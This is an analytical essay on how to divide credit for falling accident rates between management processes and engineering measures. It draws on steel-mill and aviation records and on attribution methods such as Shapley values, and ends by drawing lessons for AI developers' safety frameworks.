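# How much of industrial safety came from management and how much from engineering, and what that means for AI safety frameworks

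## Process, engineering and the fall in accidents

Flying, driving, nuclear power and factory work have all become much safer over the past century. Part of the gain came from better equipment, such as stronger furnaces, guards over moving gears and more reliable engines. Better management also helped, through training, written procedures, inspections and the reporting of near misses. Economists, engineers and safety researchers have tried in several ways to estimate how much each contributed.

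The question now matters for AI as well. Companies that build advanced AI systems publish rules for managing the dangers, and governments have begun to write similar rules into law. Some critics complain that these rules put too much weight on procedure and too little on the technical work of making the systems themselves safe. We can test that complaint against the long record of older industries, if we can interpret it correctly.

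### How far accident rates have fallen

Commercial jets have some of the best accident figures. According to Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026), the rate of fatal accidents was 60% lower in 2016–2025 than in the decade before, while departures rose by 22%. *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (Airbus, 2026) reports three fatal accidents in about 35 million flights in 2025, or 0.09 per million. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, also counts turboprops and reports an average of one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights for 2021–2025.

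Both manufacturers leave out the Air India crash of June 2025, which killed 260 people, because investigators had not yet classified its cause. Including the crash would raise the Airbus rate for 2025 from 0.09 to 0.11. A single major accident, meaning a rare event with many deaths or very large damage, can move a whole year's figure, so Airbus uses ten-year averages to judge trends.

The record for steel goes back further. *Causes and Prevention of Accidents in the Iron and Steel Industry, 1910-1919* (Chaney, 1922) reports that 61 men died in 1907 among 27,632 full-year workers in American plants, about 220 per 100,000. The true rate was probably higher, because only the better plants kept usable records that early. *Someone has to get hurt, occasionally*, a Roots of Progress essay on factory safety, wrongly compares this figure with 26.3 per 100,000 in 2019 and finds a fall of almost 90%.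 The 2019 figure is the Bureau of Labor Statistics rate for structural iron and steel workers, who put up the frames of buildings and bridges and do not work in steel mills. The CDC, the US public health agency, compares their death rates with those of other construction workers. The working years also differ, since Chaney's full-year worker put in 3,000 hours and the Bureau of Labor Statistics assumes 2,000.

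Deaths per hour worked make a fairer comparison. The 1907 figure comes to about 0.74 deaths per million hours. worldsteel's *Safety and health in the steel industry data report 2025* (2025) gives a 2024 rate of 0.016 for steelmakers worldwide, including contractors, which is about 98% lower than the 1907 rate. At 2,000 hours a year, the 2024 rate is roughly 3 deaths per 100,000 workers, close to the 3.5 for all American jobs in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *National Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries in 2019* (2020). The comparison between 1907 and 2024 is still rough, because the earlier figure covers a few American plants and the later one covers a worldwide association whose members report their own numbers.

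The death rate among structural ironworkers fell by around 96%, from about 3 per million hours in the 1910s (implied by Chaney's figures for steel erection) to 0.13 in 2019. Correcting the popular comparison makes the improvement larger in both trades.

### Process measures, engineering measures and the hierarchy of controls

Process measures are safety measures that work through what people and organisations do. They include procedures, training, audits, reporting and decision rules. A rule against reaching into a running machine is one example. Designers build engineering measures, such as a steel cover over the gears, into the equipment or its surroundings, and these work with little or no decision by the user.

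Occupational safety has a standard ranking of such measures, the hierarchy of controls. The best option is to remove the hazard altogether. Next comes substituting something less dangerous, then engineering the hazard out with guards and barriers, then rules and training, and last of all protective gear. The early American factories that The Roots of Progress describes supply an example of each:

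- Electric motors did away with the overhead shafts and belts that used to catch arms, clothing and hair.
- Safer chemicals took the place of dangerous ones such as ammonia.
- Engineers enclosed moving parts and rebuilt blast furnaces to hold their molten metal.
- Workers learned safe ways to pile materials, climb down a ladder or attach a lifting hook.
- Companies handed out goggles, gloves and hard hats.

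The measures are ranked in this order because those near the top keep working when people are tired, hurried or new to the job. Protective gear comes last, even though it is equipment, because someone has to put it on every day and it does not reduce the hazard itself.

The ranking is plausible, but it is weak evidence about what made factories safer. *What is a safety 'control'?*, a systematic review by Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell, concludes that the hierarchy rests more on professional consensus than on empirical research. It also finds no agreed definition of a safety control. Some of the literature separates physical, or "hard", defences from "soft" ones such as regulations, procedures and training, while other work uses "barrier" for a wall, a person or an organisation. Two researchers could therefore study the same factory and disagree about how much engineering contributed only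 because they classified the measures differently.

### Hard cases

A checklist is a process measure because it protects people only if the crew read it and act on it. Engineers can often build the same check into the machine, which makes it an engineering measure. Early safety engineers, for example, fitted locks that kept machines from starting until the guards were in place, so operators no longer had to remember to look.

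A warning alarm's sensor and horn are equipment and detect danger without human help, but escape still depends on a person hearing the alarm, believing it and knowing what to do. That makes an alarm closer to process than to engineering. Chaney, however, classified better signalling in railway yards as engineering.

A maintenance schedule is a process measure that keeps an engineering measure working. In one case in Chaney, a heater with a blow-off valve in bad condition exploded and killed a labourer who was eating lunch in a shanty. The recommendation was to install better valves and inspect them often, and it seems unlikely that either step would have been enough alone.

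The seat belt is an engineering measure that depends on a process measure. People have to fasten it on each journey, but it then protects them in a crash without any further decision. Steel mills had a similar measure, the safety padlock, which a repairman could use to lock a machine's switch in the open (off) position while he worked. Chaney describes a man who carried such a padlock but had not used it when the trolley he was repairing started up and killed him. The committee on the case blamed the dock's managers for failing to draw attention to the padlocks.

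These cases differ in how much a person still has to do correctly, at or near the moment of danger, for the measure to work. The same test applies to regulation, which works through what it makes people install or do, so a law's class depends on what it requires. The British Factory and Workshop Act of 1878, the earliest safety law that Raheemy and colleagues identify as requiring a control, required guards on machines, so its effect counts as engineering. A law that requires training counts as process. Seat belts have been subject to both kinds of law, an engineering requirement that carmakers fit them and a process requirement that drivers wear them.

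If every regulation counted as process because officials wrote it and inspectors enforce it, almost nothing would count as engineering, since nearly every machine guard is there because somebody ordered it.

Some laws require neither engineering changes nor management practices. Workers' compensation, which American states adopted mostly during the 1910s, obliged employers to pay for injuries whoever was at fault. The Roots of Progress reports that it raised the cost of a fatal accident from hundreds of dollars to a few thousand. Companies responded by setting up safety departments, which both bought guards and ran training. Any reduction in accidents due to the law therefore came through both engineering and management.

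### An early count from the steel mills

The choice of what to count matters as much as the choice of where to draw the line. Between 1915 and 1917 the safety committees of a large American steel company went through 1,642 disabling accidents. They judged whether a change in equipment could have prevented each one, or more care by a worker, or nothing at all, in which case they called it a trade risk. Chaney gives the results by severity:

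| Result of the accident | Cases | Preventable by engineering | Preventable by care | Trade risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks off work or less | 1,410 | 4% | 69% | 27% |
| More than six weeks off work | 164 | 10% | 60% | 30% |
| Death or major mutilation | 68 | 57% | 15% | 28% |

Engineering could have prevented 7% of all accidents, but 57% of the worst ones. A company that tracked only its total number of injuries would have concluded that preventing accidents depended almost entirely on carefulness, and would have missed most of the causes of death.

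Chaney found the same pattern in a scheme that paid foremen a bonus for fewer accidents. The bonus cut minor injuries sharply, but without other measures serious injuries tended to stay level or rise. In blast furnaces, the largest gain came from stronger construction, which almost ended "breakouts" of molten metal. Chaney measured severity in working days lost per 1,000 hours, counting a death as 6,000 days. By that measure, the drop in breakouts saved 19.6 days between 1906 and 1913, compared with 2.4 for injuries from handling tools and objects. But one breakout had killed 14 men, so a single bad year could account for much of the 19.6.

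These numbers don't fully show how much credit engineering and management each deserve. The committees judged what could have prevented the accidents that still happened, not what had already brought the rate down. They also defined engineering broadly. Chaney prints a longer list of 207 deaths and mutilations, 65% of them classed as preventable by engineering, and admits that some of the classifications are doubtful. In one of these, a grab bucket knocked an oiler off a platform. The remedy was a rule against working there while the machinery was running, which is a process measure by any ordinary definition.

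Chaney's more basic reservation is that organised safety work led companies to find and correct the structural faults. Without it, Chaney writes, the engineering changes "would never have occurred". If that is right, the 57% shows what kind of remedy was needed, but not how much credit belongs to the managers who looked for it.

### The "ages" of safety

People in aviation and safety science often divide the history of safety into a technical age, when better machines removed the failures of worse ones, a period focused on human error, and a later one focused on the organisations in which people make errors. Airbus' *Evolution of a Positive Safety Culture* follows this sequence for aviation, attributing early progress to autopilots, electronic displays and other design improvements. The industry had recognised human factors by the 1970s, and in the 1980s crew resource management, which trains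 crews to communicate and share decisions, became standard. In the 1990s the industry turned to organisational factors and introduced the safety management system, an organisation-wide set of procedures for finding hazards, reducing them, checking the result and assigning responsibility.

Transport Canada's *Background*, an undated note on safety management systems, credits the steady improvement in safety after the Second World War to technology, such as more reliable engines and navigation. It argues that because most accidents now have human or organisational causes, technology has little left to offer and safety management systems hold the most promise.

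These periods mark when the industry began to pay attention to each class of causes. Neither document uses them to measure how much of the decline came from addressing each class. Older kinds of effort also continued alongside the new ones. Manufacturers kept introducing safer generations of jets throughout the organisational age, so Boeing's 60% fall between the last two decades is compatible with almost any split between management and engineering.

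Before 1920, American steel companies were strengthening furnaces, training workers and setting up safety committees at the same time, so not every industry went through the ages of safety one after another.

Another weakness in Transport Canada's inference is that a human cause does not rule out a technical remedy. In one of the steel cases, an elevator caught a man after he had failed to insert a safety pin. The entry in Chaney calls him "evidently negligent" but also notes that a safer device was possible.

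### The same division in AI

In AI, the most visible process measure is the safety framework, a developer's published rules for testing its models (the trained programs at the core of AI systems) for dangerous abilities. The framework also includes rules for what the developer will do when a model reaches a set threshold.

Some technical researchers work on changing the model itself. Alignment research tries to make the model pursue the aims its developers intend, which corresponds to safer design in industry, such as a furnace built not to burst. The comparison is imperfect because a builder can specify the thickness of a furnace wall, but developers have to train a model and then find out how it behaves. Other engineers leave the model as it is and put safeguards around it, such as filters that block dangerous requests and limits on who may use the system. These correspond to the guards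 over a machine's gears.

A third group tests what a model can do, how it behaves under pressure and, where they can, what goes on inside it. Like the inspection of a boiler valve, this testing prevents nothing until somebody acts on the result. It therefore relies on process more than the other technical work does, and a framework's thresholds are one attempt to decide that action in advance.

The rules in a framework can require engineering as well as process. As with regulation, the test is what each rule compels. A commitment to hold a review meeting before release compels a procedure, while a commitment to withhold a model until its filters withstand expert attack compels a safeguard.

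## What it means to give a cause its share of a gain

Chaney's point that organised safety work led to the engineering changes in the steel mills raises the problem of attribution, or how to divide credit for a change in an outcome among its causes. Better accident records would not solve this problem, because even if we knew exactly how many people would have died with and without each measure, there might be no single answer to what share of the change came from process.

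To see why, suppose a type of machine kills 100 people a year. Its makers start fitting a protective device that halves the risk of death for anyone who uses it, but only a fifth of operators use it, so deaths fall to 90. The government then passes a law requiring operators to use the device. Everyone complies, and deaths fall to 50. Without the device, the law would have prevented no deaths.

| Measures in place | Deaths a year | Lives saved |
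|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100 | 0 |
| Device only | 90 | 10 |
| Law only | 100 | 0 |
| Device and law | 50 | 50 |

Roughly speaking, seat belts are an engineering measure and the laws on wearing them are a process measure.

### The order of counting

We can divide the 50 lives by adding the measures one at a time and seeing how far deaths fall at each step, but the split depends on the order. If we add the device first, it saves 10 lives and the law saves another 40, so process gets 80% of the credit. If we add the law first, it saves no one, and the device gets credit for all 50.

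Both calculations use the same four death counts, and in both the shares add up to 50. They differ in how they credit the 40 people who survive only when both measures are in place. This is an interaction, meaning that the effect of one measure depends on whether the other is present. Bank analysts face the same difficulty when they explain why two forecasts differ. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) shows that changing the inputs in any order gives an exact breakdown of the total, but that the order can materially change how much is credited to each input. The fact that the shares add up to the total is therefore not evidence that the split is right.

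Crediting each measure with the lives it added when it was introduced gives the whole joint gain to whichever measure came last. The device came first, so this rule credits it with 10 lives and the law with 40. Suppose instead that the government had first required operators to use any available protection, and the makers had invented the device a year later. The same two measures would have saved the same 50 people, but the rule would have credited all 50 to the device.

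### The Shapley value

The mathematician Lloyd Shapley published a way around the problem in 1953, in work on how to divide what a group earns together. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, explains it by imagining that the members join one at a time, with every order equally likely. Each member's value is the average amount it adds on joining. For safety measures, let v(S) be the number of lives saved by a set of measures S, and let P be the set already in place when measure i arrives. Measure i then adds v(P with i) − v(P), and its Shapley value is the average of that difference over all possible orders.

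The device saves 10 more lives in one order and 50 more in the other, so its value is the average, 30. The law saves 40 more or none, so its value is 20. Because the law counts as process, process now gets 20 of the 50 lives saved, or 40% of the credit.

Shapley's rule is the only one that meets three conditions. Members who contribute equally get equal shares, the shares add up to the total, and a member's share of two separate gains combined is the sum of its shares of each. In one of Shapley's examples, one trader owns a left glove and another owns a right glove. A pair is worth a dollar and a single glove is worth nothing, so each trader gets 50 cents. In the same way, the device and the law each get 20 of the 40 lives they save jointly, and the device keeps the 10 it saves alone.

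Epidemiologists use the same average to divide cases of disease among risk factors. *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* (Ferguson, O'Connell and O'Donnell, 2020) traces the method to Eide and Gefeller in 1995. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* (Mason and Tu, 2008) quotes the objection of Rowe and colleagues that such averages "do not represent realistic scenarios", because they assume that one risk factor disappears completely while the others stay the same. The machine example is odd in a similar way, since half the weight goes to an order in which a law requires people to use something that does not exist.

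A more serious difficulty for comparing process with engineering is that the answer depends on how finely we divide the measures. Suppose we count the law as two measures, the statute and the inspectors who enforce it, and neither has any effect without the other. Credit for the 40 lives that the device and the law save together is now split three ways. The device's value falls from 30 to about 23, and the statute and the inspectors get about 13 each. The process share rises from 40% to 53%, even though the machine, the law and the number of deaths are the same. A researcher who lists training, audits and reporting separately, but enters "better engines" as a single item, could favour process in the same way.

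### Removing one measure at a time

Another approach is the usual counterfactual, which starts with both measures in place and removes one while the rest stays the same. Without the device, deaths return to 100 and the whole gain disappears, so the device gets 100% of the credit. Without the law, deaths rise to 90 and 40 of the 50 lives saved are lost, so the law gets 80%.

The total of 180% is a direct result of the interaction, not a mistake. *The Shapley Value*, a set of course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, gives the extreme case, in which a group produces something only if every member takes part. If any member leaves, the group produces nothing, so each member has a claim to the whole product.

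The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman set out the theory behind such totals in 1976. *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology* (Rothman and Greenland, 2005) defines a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that together inevitably produce a disease. Each condition is a component cause. A light needs a working bulb, sound wiring and power as well as a switch that is on, but people tend to call the switch *the* cause because it is the part they operate. Blocking any one component prevents the outcome, so a single case of disease can be attributed in full to each of several causes.

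Rothman and Greenland's hypothetical figures for head and neck cancer show how the shares overlap. Among people who both smoke and drink, the rate is 12 cases per 100,000 a year. It would be 3 if they drank but did not smoke, and 4 if they smoked but did not drink. Smoking therefore accounts for 9 of the 12 cases (75%) and alcohol for 8 (67%), which adds up to 142%. With more causes the sum can be higher, and they conclude that it has "no upper limit".

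In the 1970s, scientists at the US National Institutes of Health proposed that exposures at work caused up to 40% of cancers. Some critics replied that smoking, diet and alcohol accounted for so many cancers that work could have caused only a few. This would follow only if each case had a single cause. Transport Canada makes the same assumption when it argues that technology has little left to offer because most accidents now have human or organisational causes.

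The shares assigned to different causes can overlap even after statistical adjustment. Mason and Tu describe a study of a childhood brain tumour in which the researchers adjusted each of two risk factors for the other. Birth weight still accounted for 56% of cases and the mother's consumption of processed lunchmeat for 52%, but the two together accounted for only 79%.

One way to avoid counting anyone twice is to credit combinations of causes. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* does this with "causal pie weights", which add up to 100%. In the machine example, 20% of the gain would go to the device alone and 80% to the device and law together. This is probably the most faithful summary of the four death counts, because it needs no rule for dividing the lives that the device and law saved together. But it doesn't settle how much credit process and engineering each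 deserve.

Even this method needs assumptions about individuals, because totals may not show that two causes interact. *On causal and preventive interdependence* (Pearce and Greenland, 2023) gives the example of two people exposed to two hazards. One falls ill if either hazard is present, and the other only if both are. Each hazard alone makes one person ill and the two together make two people ill, so the effects appear to add up, even though the second person's illness depends on both hazards.

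### Comparing firms or countries

Researchers often cannot add or remove a measure, so they compare places that differ and ask how much of the variation each factor explains. The geneticist Richard Lewontin attacked this practice in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted 2006), written during a dispute over whether genes or environment explained differences in IQ. Lewontin argues that if two men both lay bricks for a wall, we can count the bricks each laid. But if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, he says, it would be absurd to compare the volume of mortar with the volume of bricks.

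Statisticians had tried to avoid this problem with the analysis of variance, which estimates how much of the variation around an outcome's average is associated with each factor. Lewontin argued that this answers a different question from the original one, and that the answer is "local", meaning that it depends on the mix of conditions in the population studied.

In a hypothetical country where every region has the device but only half have the law, deaths are 90 in regions without the law and 50 in regions with it, so the law explains all the variation. In a second country, every region has the law but only half have the device. Deaths are 100 without the device and 50 with it, so the device explains all the variation. Rothman and Greenland give a similar example, in which some chickens develop yellow legs only if they have certain genes and eat yellow corn. A farmer who feeds yellow corn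 to several breeds will call the trait genetic, while one who keeps only the susceptible breed and varies the feed will attribute it to diet.

Eliminating differences in a factor also need not reduce the variation, even if that factor explains much of it. Suppose a country's regions divide equally among the four combinations in the table. The standard deviation of deaths, which measures how widely they spread around the average, is then about 21. If every region adopts the law, deaths are either 100 or 50 in each region, and the standard deviation rises to 25.

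This matters for safety research because good equipment tends to spread until everyone has it. If a group of airlines all fly the same jets, the design of the jets cannot explain any difference in their accident rates, even if it has saved many lives. Management could explain much of the difference between these airlines, but that would not show that management produced most of the long-term gain in safety.

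Health research has a real example of such a contrast. *Pivoting from decomposing correlates to developing solutions* (Frakt, Jha and Glied, 2020) reports that comparisons at a single time suggest medical care contributes 10–20% to people's health. Other work attributes 40–50% of the gain in length of life since the mid-20th century to medical care. The first figure describes differences between people and the second describes a change over time, so they don't contradict each other.

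Lewontin allows an exception when each measure has the same effect whether or not the other is present. Their effects then add, and the shares no longer depend on the order or the mix. A training course that saved 15 people with or without the device would be credited with 15 by every method in this section. Researchers often assume this independence, sometimes because they found only a small interaction in their data. Lewontin calls that reasoning partly circular, because a study covering a narrow range of conditions will usually underestimate the interaction.

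### When process produces the engineering

Now suppose that the manufacturer adds the device because of a reporting programme, in which staff collect accounts of near misses. Managers learn about the hazard from the reports and pay for the device. A process measure has then produced an engineering measure, as when a safety framework requires an AI developer to add a filter.

If nobody else would have found the hazard, then without the programme there would have been no device and nothing for the law to enforce. The programme therefore gets 100% of the credit, as does the device, and the law gets 80%. The Shapley shares still add up to 50 lives, but the device's share drops from 60% to 37%, and process, which now includes both the programme and the law, gets 63%.

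Mason and Tu would follow the causal sequence instead of averaging over orders. In their main example, smoking during pregnancy leads to low birth weight, which leads to intellectual disability. They count smoking first, including the harm it does through birth weight, and attribute to birth weight only the harm that smoking does not explain. By that rule, the reporting programme would get credit for all 50 lives saved if the device and the law both followed from it. But somebody set up the programme, perhaps because a compensation law had made accidents expensive, so the credit could move back another step, and the rule gives no point at which to stop.

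Counting only the last link in the causal chain has the opposite fault, because it leaves out earlier causes. *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research* (Wang, 2026) describes how the Global Burden of Disease Study, a worldwide count of deaths and disability, assigns each death to exactly one cause "close to the body", such as lung cancer but not smoking. The causes on the list already add up to 100%, so no share is left for causes further back. An accident study built this way would credit the device and miss the programme.

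It is more useful to ask what would have happened without the programme. Rothman and Greenland count something as a cause even if the event would still have occurred later without it. Suppose an inspector would have found the same hazard five years later, and the device and law would have followed just as quickly. The programme then deserves credit for five years of the gain, or 250 lives, but none after that. The delay is hard to estimate, but other manufacturers can provide some evidence. If rivals without a reporting programme fitted the device at about the same time, the programme probably made little difference.

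### Four questions about credit

People who ask how much process contributed may be asking any of four questions, and each has a different answer in the machine example.

| Question | What it asks | Answer with both measures in place |
|---|---|---|
| Total share | How much of the past gain does each measure deserve? | Device 30 lives and law 20 by the Shapley value, but other rules differ |
| Effect of one more unit | What would a little more of the measure do now? | More enforcement would save nobody, because everyone already complies |
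| Necessity | What would we lose without it? | 50 lives a year without the device, 40 without the law |
| Value for money | What does each further life saved cost? | The death counts alone cannot tell us |

The law accounts for a large share of the past gain, and most of that gain depended on it, but strengthening it further would save no one else. A device that cut the risk by 60% instead of 50% would save ten more people a year. Before the law, when only a fifth of operators used the device, the same improvement would have saved two. Rothman and Greenland point out that a cause's strength depends on how common its partner causes are, so the effect of one more unit of a measure can change even when the measure itself does not.

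A measure can also have a respectable share of a gain but almost no effect by itself. *Structural limits of single-barrier reform in algorithmic recourse* simulates people who must get past eleven barriers in a row to correct an algorithm's decision about them. The largest Shapley share for any barrier is 11%, but removing one barrier while the other ten remain achieves almost nothing. The paper treats the shares as an allocation within its model and "not as a causal claim". When measures depend on each other this heavily, it makes sense to evaluate them as a package.

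Which measure to fund first also depends on cost. Suppose only the basic device is in place, enforcing the law would cost $20 million a year, and the better device would cost an extra $30 million. The law would save 40 people at $0.5 million each. The better device would save two people at $15 million each, or ten at $3 million each if the law were already in force. The government should start with the law, even though the device has the larger Shapley value.

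A government choosing what to do next needs to know what a change would cost and what effect it would have, given the measures already in place. Executive Order 12866 of 1993, quoted in OMB's *Circular A-4* (2023), told American agencies to choose the regulatory approach that maximises net benefits unless a statute requires another. Necessity matters when a government is deciding whether to repeal a law or cut a programme, but a cause's total share of past gains is not enough to make either kind of decision.

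Frakt and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about health. Dividing responsibility for health among causes whose shares add up to 100% doesn't show how far anyone can change those causes, so they want policy to rest on evaluations of actual interventions. The shares also go out of date. In the 1980s researchers attributed AIDS deaths entirely to behaviour, because medicine could do little. Now that effective drugs exist, a death from AIDS is at least partly a failure of health care. By the same reasoning, a finding that management produced 40% of an industry's past safety improvement would be no reason to give it 40% of the next safety budget.

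## What accident investigations show, and what they miss

Accident reports seem a natural source of evidence on how much safety depends on people and how much on machines, and aviation has some of the most thorough. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates airline accidents and publishes final reports with a probable cause and any contributing factors. Researchers sort those causes into categories and count them. Many of the percentages people quote about human error come from such counts.

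### From an accident report to a percentage

*The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System* (Shappell and Wiegmann, 2000) describes HFACS, a common scheme for sorting the human causes of accidents, which the two psychologists first built from more than 300 US naval aviation accidents. The scheme has four levels of human failure. The crew's unsafe acts are closest to the crash, and may be errors of skill, decision or perception, or deliberate violations of the rules. The next level is preconditions such as fatigue and poor coordination in the cockpit, followed by bad supervision, and finally the organisation's choices about money, schedules and procedures.

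Shappell, Detwiler and colleagues (2006), in *Human Error and Commercial Aviation Accidents*, applied HFACS to American commercial aviation accidents from 1990 to 2002. They started with 1,516 accidents and kept the 1,020 in which the NTSB had named an error by aircrew or supervisors. Six flight instructors had about 16 hours of HFACS training, and at least two of them coded each accident independently. They agreed more than 85% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. Human factors specialists then checked the codes and changed fewer than 5%.

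Skill errors appeared in 56.5% of the accidents, decision errors in 36.7%, violations in 23.1% and perception errors in 6.5%. These add up to 123% because one accident can involve several types.

The coding was careful, but the coders could only classify causes that the NTSB had already named. If an investigator never looked into an airline's training budget, the coders could not count it as a cause. The largest organisational category, faulty operating processes, appeared in only 5% of the accidents. Shappell and colleagues compare this with a study of 48 accidents in India, which used the same scheme and found organisational influences in 52%. They suspect that American investigators under-report management failures. The Indian sample mixed different kinds of flying, but differences in what investigators looked for probably explain part of such a large gap.

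The causes counted also depend on who analyses the reports. In *‘Systemic Failures’ and ‘Human Error’ in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports*, Johnson and Holloway independently analysed the same 27 reports. One attributed 31 of 53 probable causes to human error (just under 60%), and the other attributed 33 of 44 (75%). Both found that management was almost never a probable cause (about 1%) but often a contributory factor (27%). For a group of accidents from 1998, one analyst recorded an engineering problem, flaws in the design of the aircraft, while the other recorded the management failures behind those flaws.

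### Where "70 to 80%" comes from

The safety researcher Rasmussen (1999) noted that analyses of industrial accidents often blamed human error in 70–80% of cases. Shappell and Wiegmann attribute the same share of aviation accidents "at least in part" to human error, citing their own earlier paper on military flying, *U.S. Naval Aviation Mishaps, 1977-92* (1996).

Other military counts are close to the range. *Military Aircraft Safety*, a briefing by the US General Accounting Office, found that human error contributed to 73% of the most serious mishaps in fiscal years 1994 and 1995. *Human Error and Crew Resource Management Failures in Naval Aviation Mishaps* (Wiegmann and Shappell) put the share at over 75% for naval jets and helicopters. The share is lower for airlines. In the 2006 study, 68% of all commercial accidents involved an error by crew or supervisors, but four-fifths of those accidents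 happened to commuter planes and air taxis. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) counted only errors by pilots and found an even lower share.

| Flights | What counted | Share of accidents | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| US military, 1994–95 | Human error contributed | 73% | *Military Aircraft Safety* |
| US commuter planes and air taxis, 1990–2002 | Error by crew or supervisors | 75% | Shappell and colleagues |
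| US airlines, 1990–2002 | Error by crew or supervisors | 45% | Shappell and colleagues |
| US airlines, 1983–2002 | Error by pilots | 32% | Baker and colleagues |

Even a correct figure for the share of accidents caused by human error can mislead, because the share can rise while human error becomes rarer. In the naval data, mishaps from human error and mishaps from mechanical or environmental causes both fell steadily over 16 years, but the human ones fell more slowly. Suppose a fleet has 100 accidents a year, 50 from human error and 50 from mechanical failure. If better training cuts the human ones to 30 and better engines cut the mechanical ones to 10, the human share rises from 50% to 75% even though crews cause 40% fewer accidents. Transport Canada's argument that technology has little left to offer relies on a share of this kind.

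Versions of the claim in other fields rest on weaker evidence. H. W. Heinrich, an early American writer on factory safety, blamed as many as 85% of injuries on workers' unsafe acts. According to ISHN's *What was Heinrich thinking* (2011), his evidence was thousands of accident reports completed by supervisors, who usually blamed the employee. People also often say that human error causes more than nine in ten road crashes. Autocar traces this figure to a US survey of 5,470 crashes that recorded a "critical reason" for each, defined as the last event in the causal chain. That event is usually something a driver did, whatever else went wrong earlier.

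### How pilot error changed over twenty years

Baker and colleagues avoided some of these problems by calculating rates per flight as well as shares. They started with the 604 accidents that the NTSB recorded for domestic US airlines between 1983 and 2002 and excluded 46, mostly because information was missing. An experienced commercial pilot read the remaining 558 reports and coded the circumstances and any pilot errors. The researchers then compared four five-year periods.

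| Mishaps per 10 million flights | 1983–87 | 1998–2002 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All mishaps | 34.0 | 33.7 | About level |
| Any pilot error | 14.2 | 8.5 | −40% |
| Poor decisions | 6.2 | 1.8 | −71% |
| Poor decisions about weather | 4.6 | 1.1 | −76% |
| Mishandled wind or runway conditions | 2.5 | 0.54 | −78% |
| Poor crew interaction | 2.8 | 0.9 | −68% |
| No pilot error | 19.8 | 25.2 | +27% |

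Carelessness and clumsy handling of the aircraft showed no trend. The overall rate stayed level because more accidents happened on the ground, such as during pushback from the gate or when a vehicle struck a parked aircraft. The share of mishaps that killed the captain fell from 11.8% to 1.6%, partly because these ground accidents were mostly less deadly. Better crash protection in newer aircraft may also have contributed.

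Some of the largest percentages are based on very few events. The rates for poor crew interaction imply about nine mishaps in the first period and five in the last, while the number of flights grew by around 70%. The fall in the rate is statistically significant, but its exact size is uncertain.

Baker and colleagues write that the improvement may reflect better training "as well as technological advances that facilitate good decisions". Better weather cannot explain it, since the proportion of mishaps involving bad weather fell by only 17%. New cockpit displays helped pilots steer around storms and see exactly where they were, while airlines were teaching crews to work together. Both changes reached the whole industry, so the study could not compare airlines that had only one of them. Controlled trials of crew training can separate their effects better than accident records can.

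The study does establish that the amount of pilot error can change, rather than being a fixed remainder after engineers have done their work. Equipment may well have caused the change it found.

### Crew error with an equipment remedy

A category such as "crew error" describes how an accident happened, but it doesn't establish that more training is the remedy. Early aircraft had similar levers for the flaps and the landing gear, and pilots who meant to raise the flaps after landing sometimes raised the wheels. Either training or a differently shaped knob on one of the levers could have reduced this error.

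The most important example is controlled flight into terrain, in which a crew flies a working aircraft into the ground. Shappell and Wiegmann describe how this can happen at night, when pilots over dark, featureless ground feel that they are higher than they are, and some descend too early. HFACS classifies the pilot's response to this illusion as a perceptual error. The crashes continued even though instructors had long taught pilots to trust their instruments over their eyes in these conditions.

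In the late 1960s the engineer Don Bateman developed a warning device that used radio waves to measure an aircraft's height and how quickly the ground was approaching. American regulators required it on large airliners after a TWA jet hit a Virginia mountainside in December 1974, killing all 92 people on board. According to a commonly quoted count, fatal crashes of this type among large passenger aircraft fell from about 3.5 a year to 2. That figure is rough, and airports were also improving their radar and landing aids, so the device probably does not account for the whole decline.

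The first ground-proximity warning devices measured only the distance to the ground directly below, so they gave little warning of a steep slope ahead. In December 1995 an American Airlines jet flew into a mountain near Cali, Colombia, and 159 people died. The alarm sounded about 12 seconds before impact. The crew applied full power but left the speed brakes out, which reduced their climb. A new version introduced in 1996 compared the aircraft's position with a stored terrain map and could warn the crew up to a minute ahead. By 2005 US rules required this kind of system on turbine-powered aircraft with six or more passenger seats.

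Shappell and colleagues found few perceptual errors in the airline and commuter accidents they studied. They attribute this partly to better avionics, ground-collision warnings and greater awareness of illusions, but also note that commercial flying involves fewer violent manoeuvres than military flying.

The official explanations of these crashes still often focus on the crew. When a Korean Air jumbo jet hit a hill in Guam in 1997, killing 228 people, the NTSB's probable cause consisted entirely of failures by the captain, first officer and flight engineer, as quoted in Aerossurance's *NTSB Probable Causes and Bad Apples (and the Bad Apple Index)*. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had deliberately restricted a ground system that should have alerted controllers to the low aircraft, because the system had been producing too many false alarms. The investigators listed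 this restriction as a contributing factor.

A terrain alarm works only if the crew acts on it. One of the Canadian reports that Johnson and Holloway read describes a crew descending through cloud when the device called out "Terrain, Terrain". Company procedure required an immediate maximum climb, but at 100 feet the crew were still descending at 850 feet a minute. The device and the rule about obeying it therefore interact, much like the protective device and the law in the machine example. Still, the record for this type of crash changed mainly because of new equipment, and someone who read only the cause codes would have had no reason to expect that.

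### The Boeing 737 MAX

Investigators can also trace a fault in the equipment back to management. Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines, mounted further forward than on earlier 737s. To correct the effect on handling, its engineers added software that could push the nose down automatically, relying on one sensor at a time. False readings triggered the software repeatedly on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

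A count by immediate cause would put these accidents under engineering and leave out the failures of management and oversight. Boeing made the software much more powerful during development but did not make this clear to the FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know, and the pilots' manual did not explain the software. The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. A US House committee concluded in 2020 that faulty engineering assumptions, secrecy among Boeing's managers and grossly inadequate oversight all contributed to the accidents.

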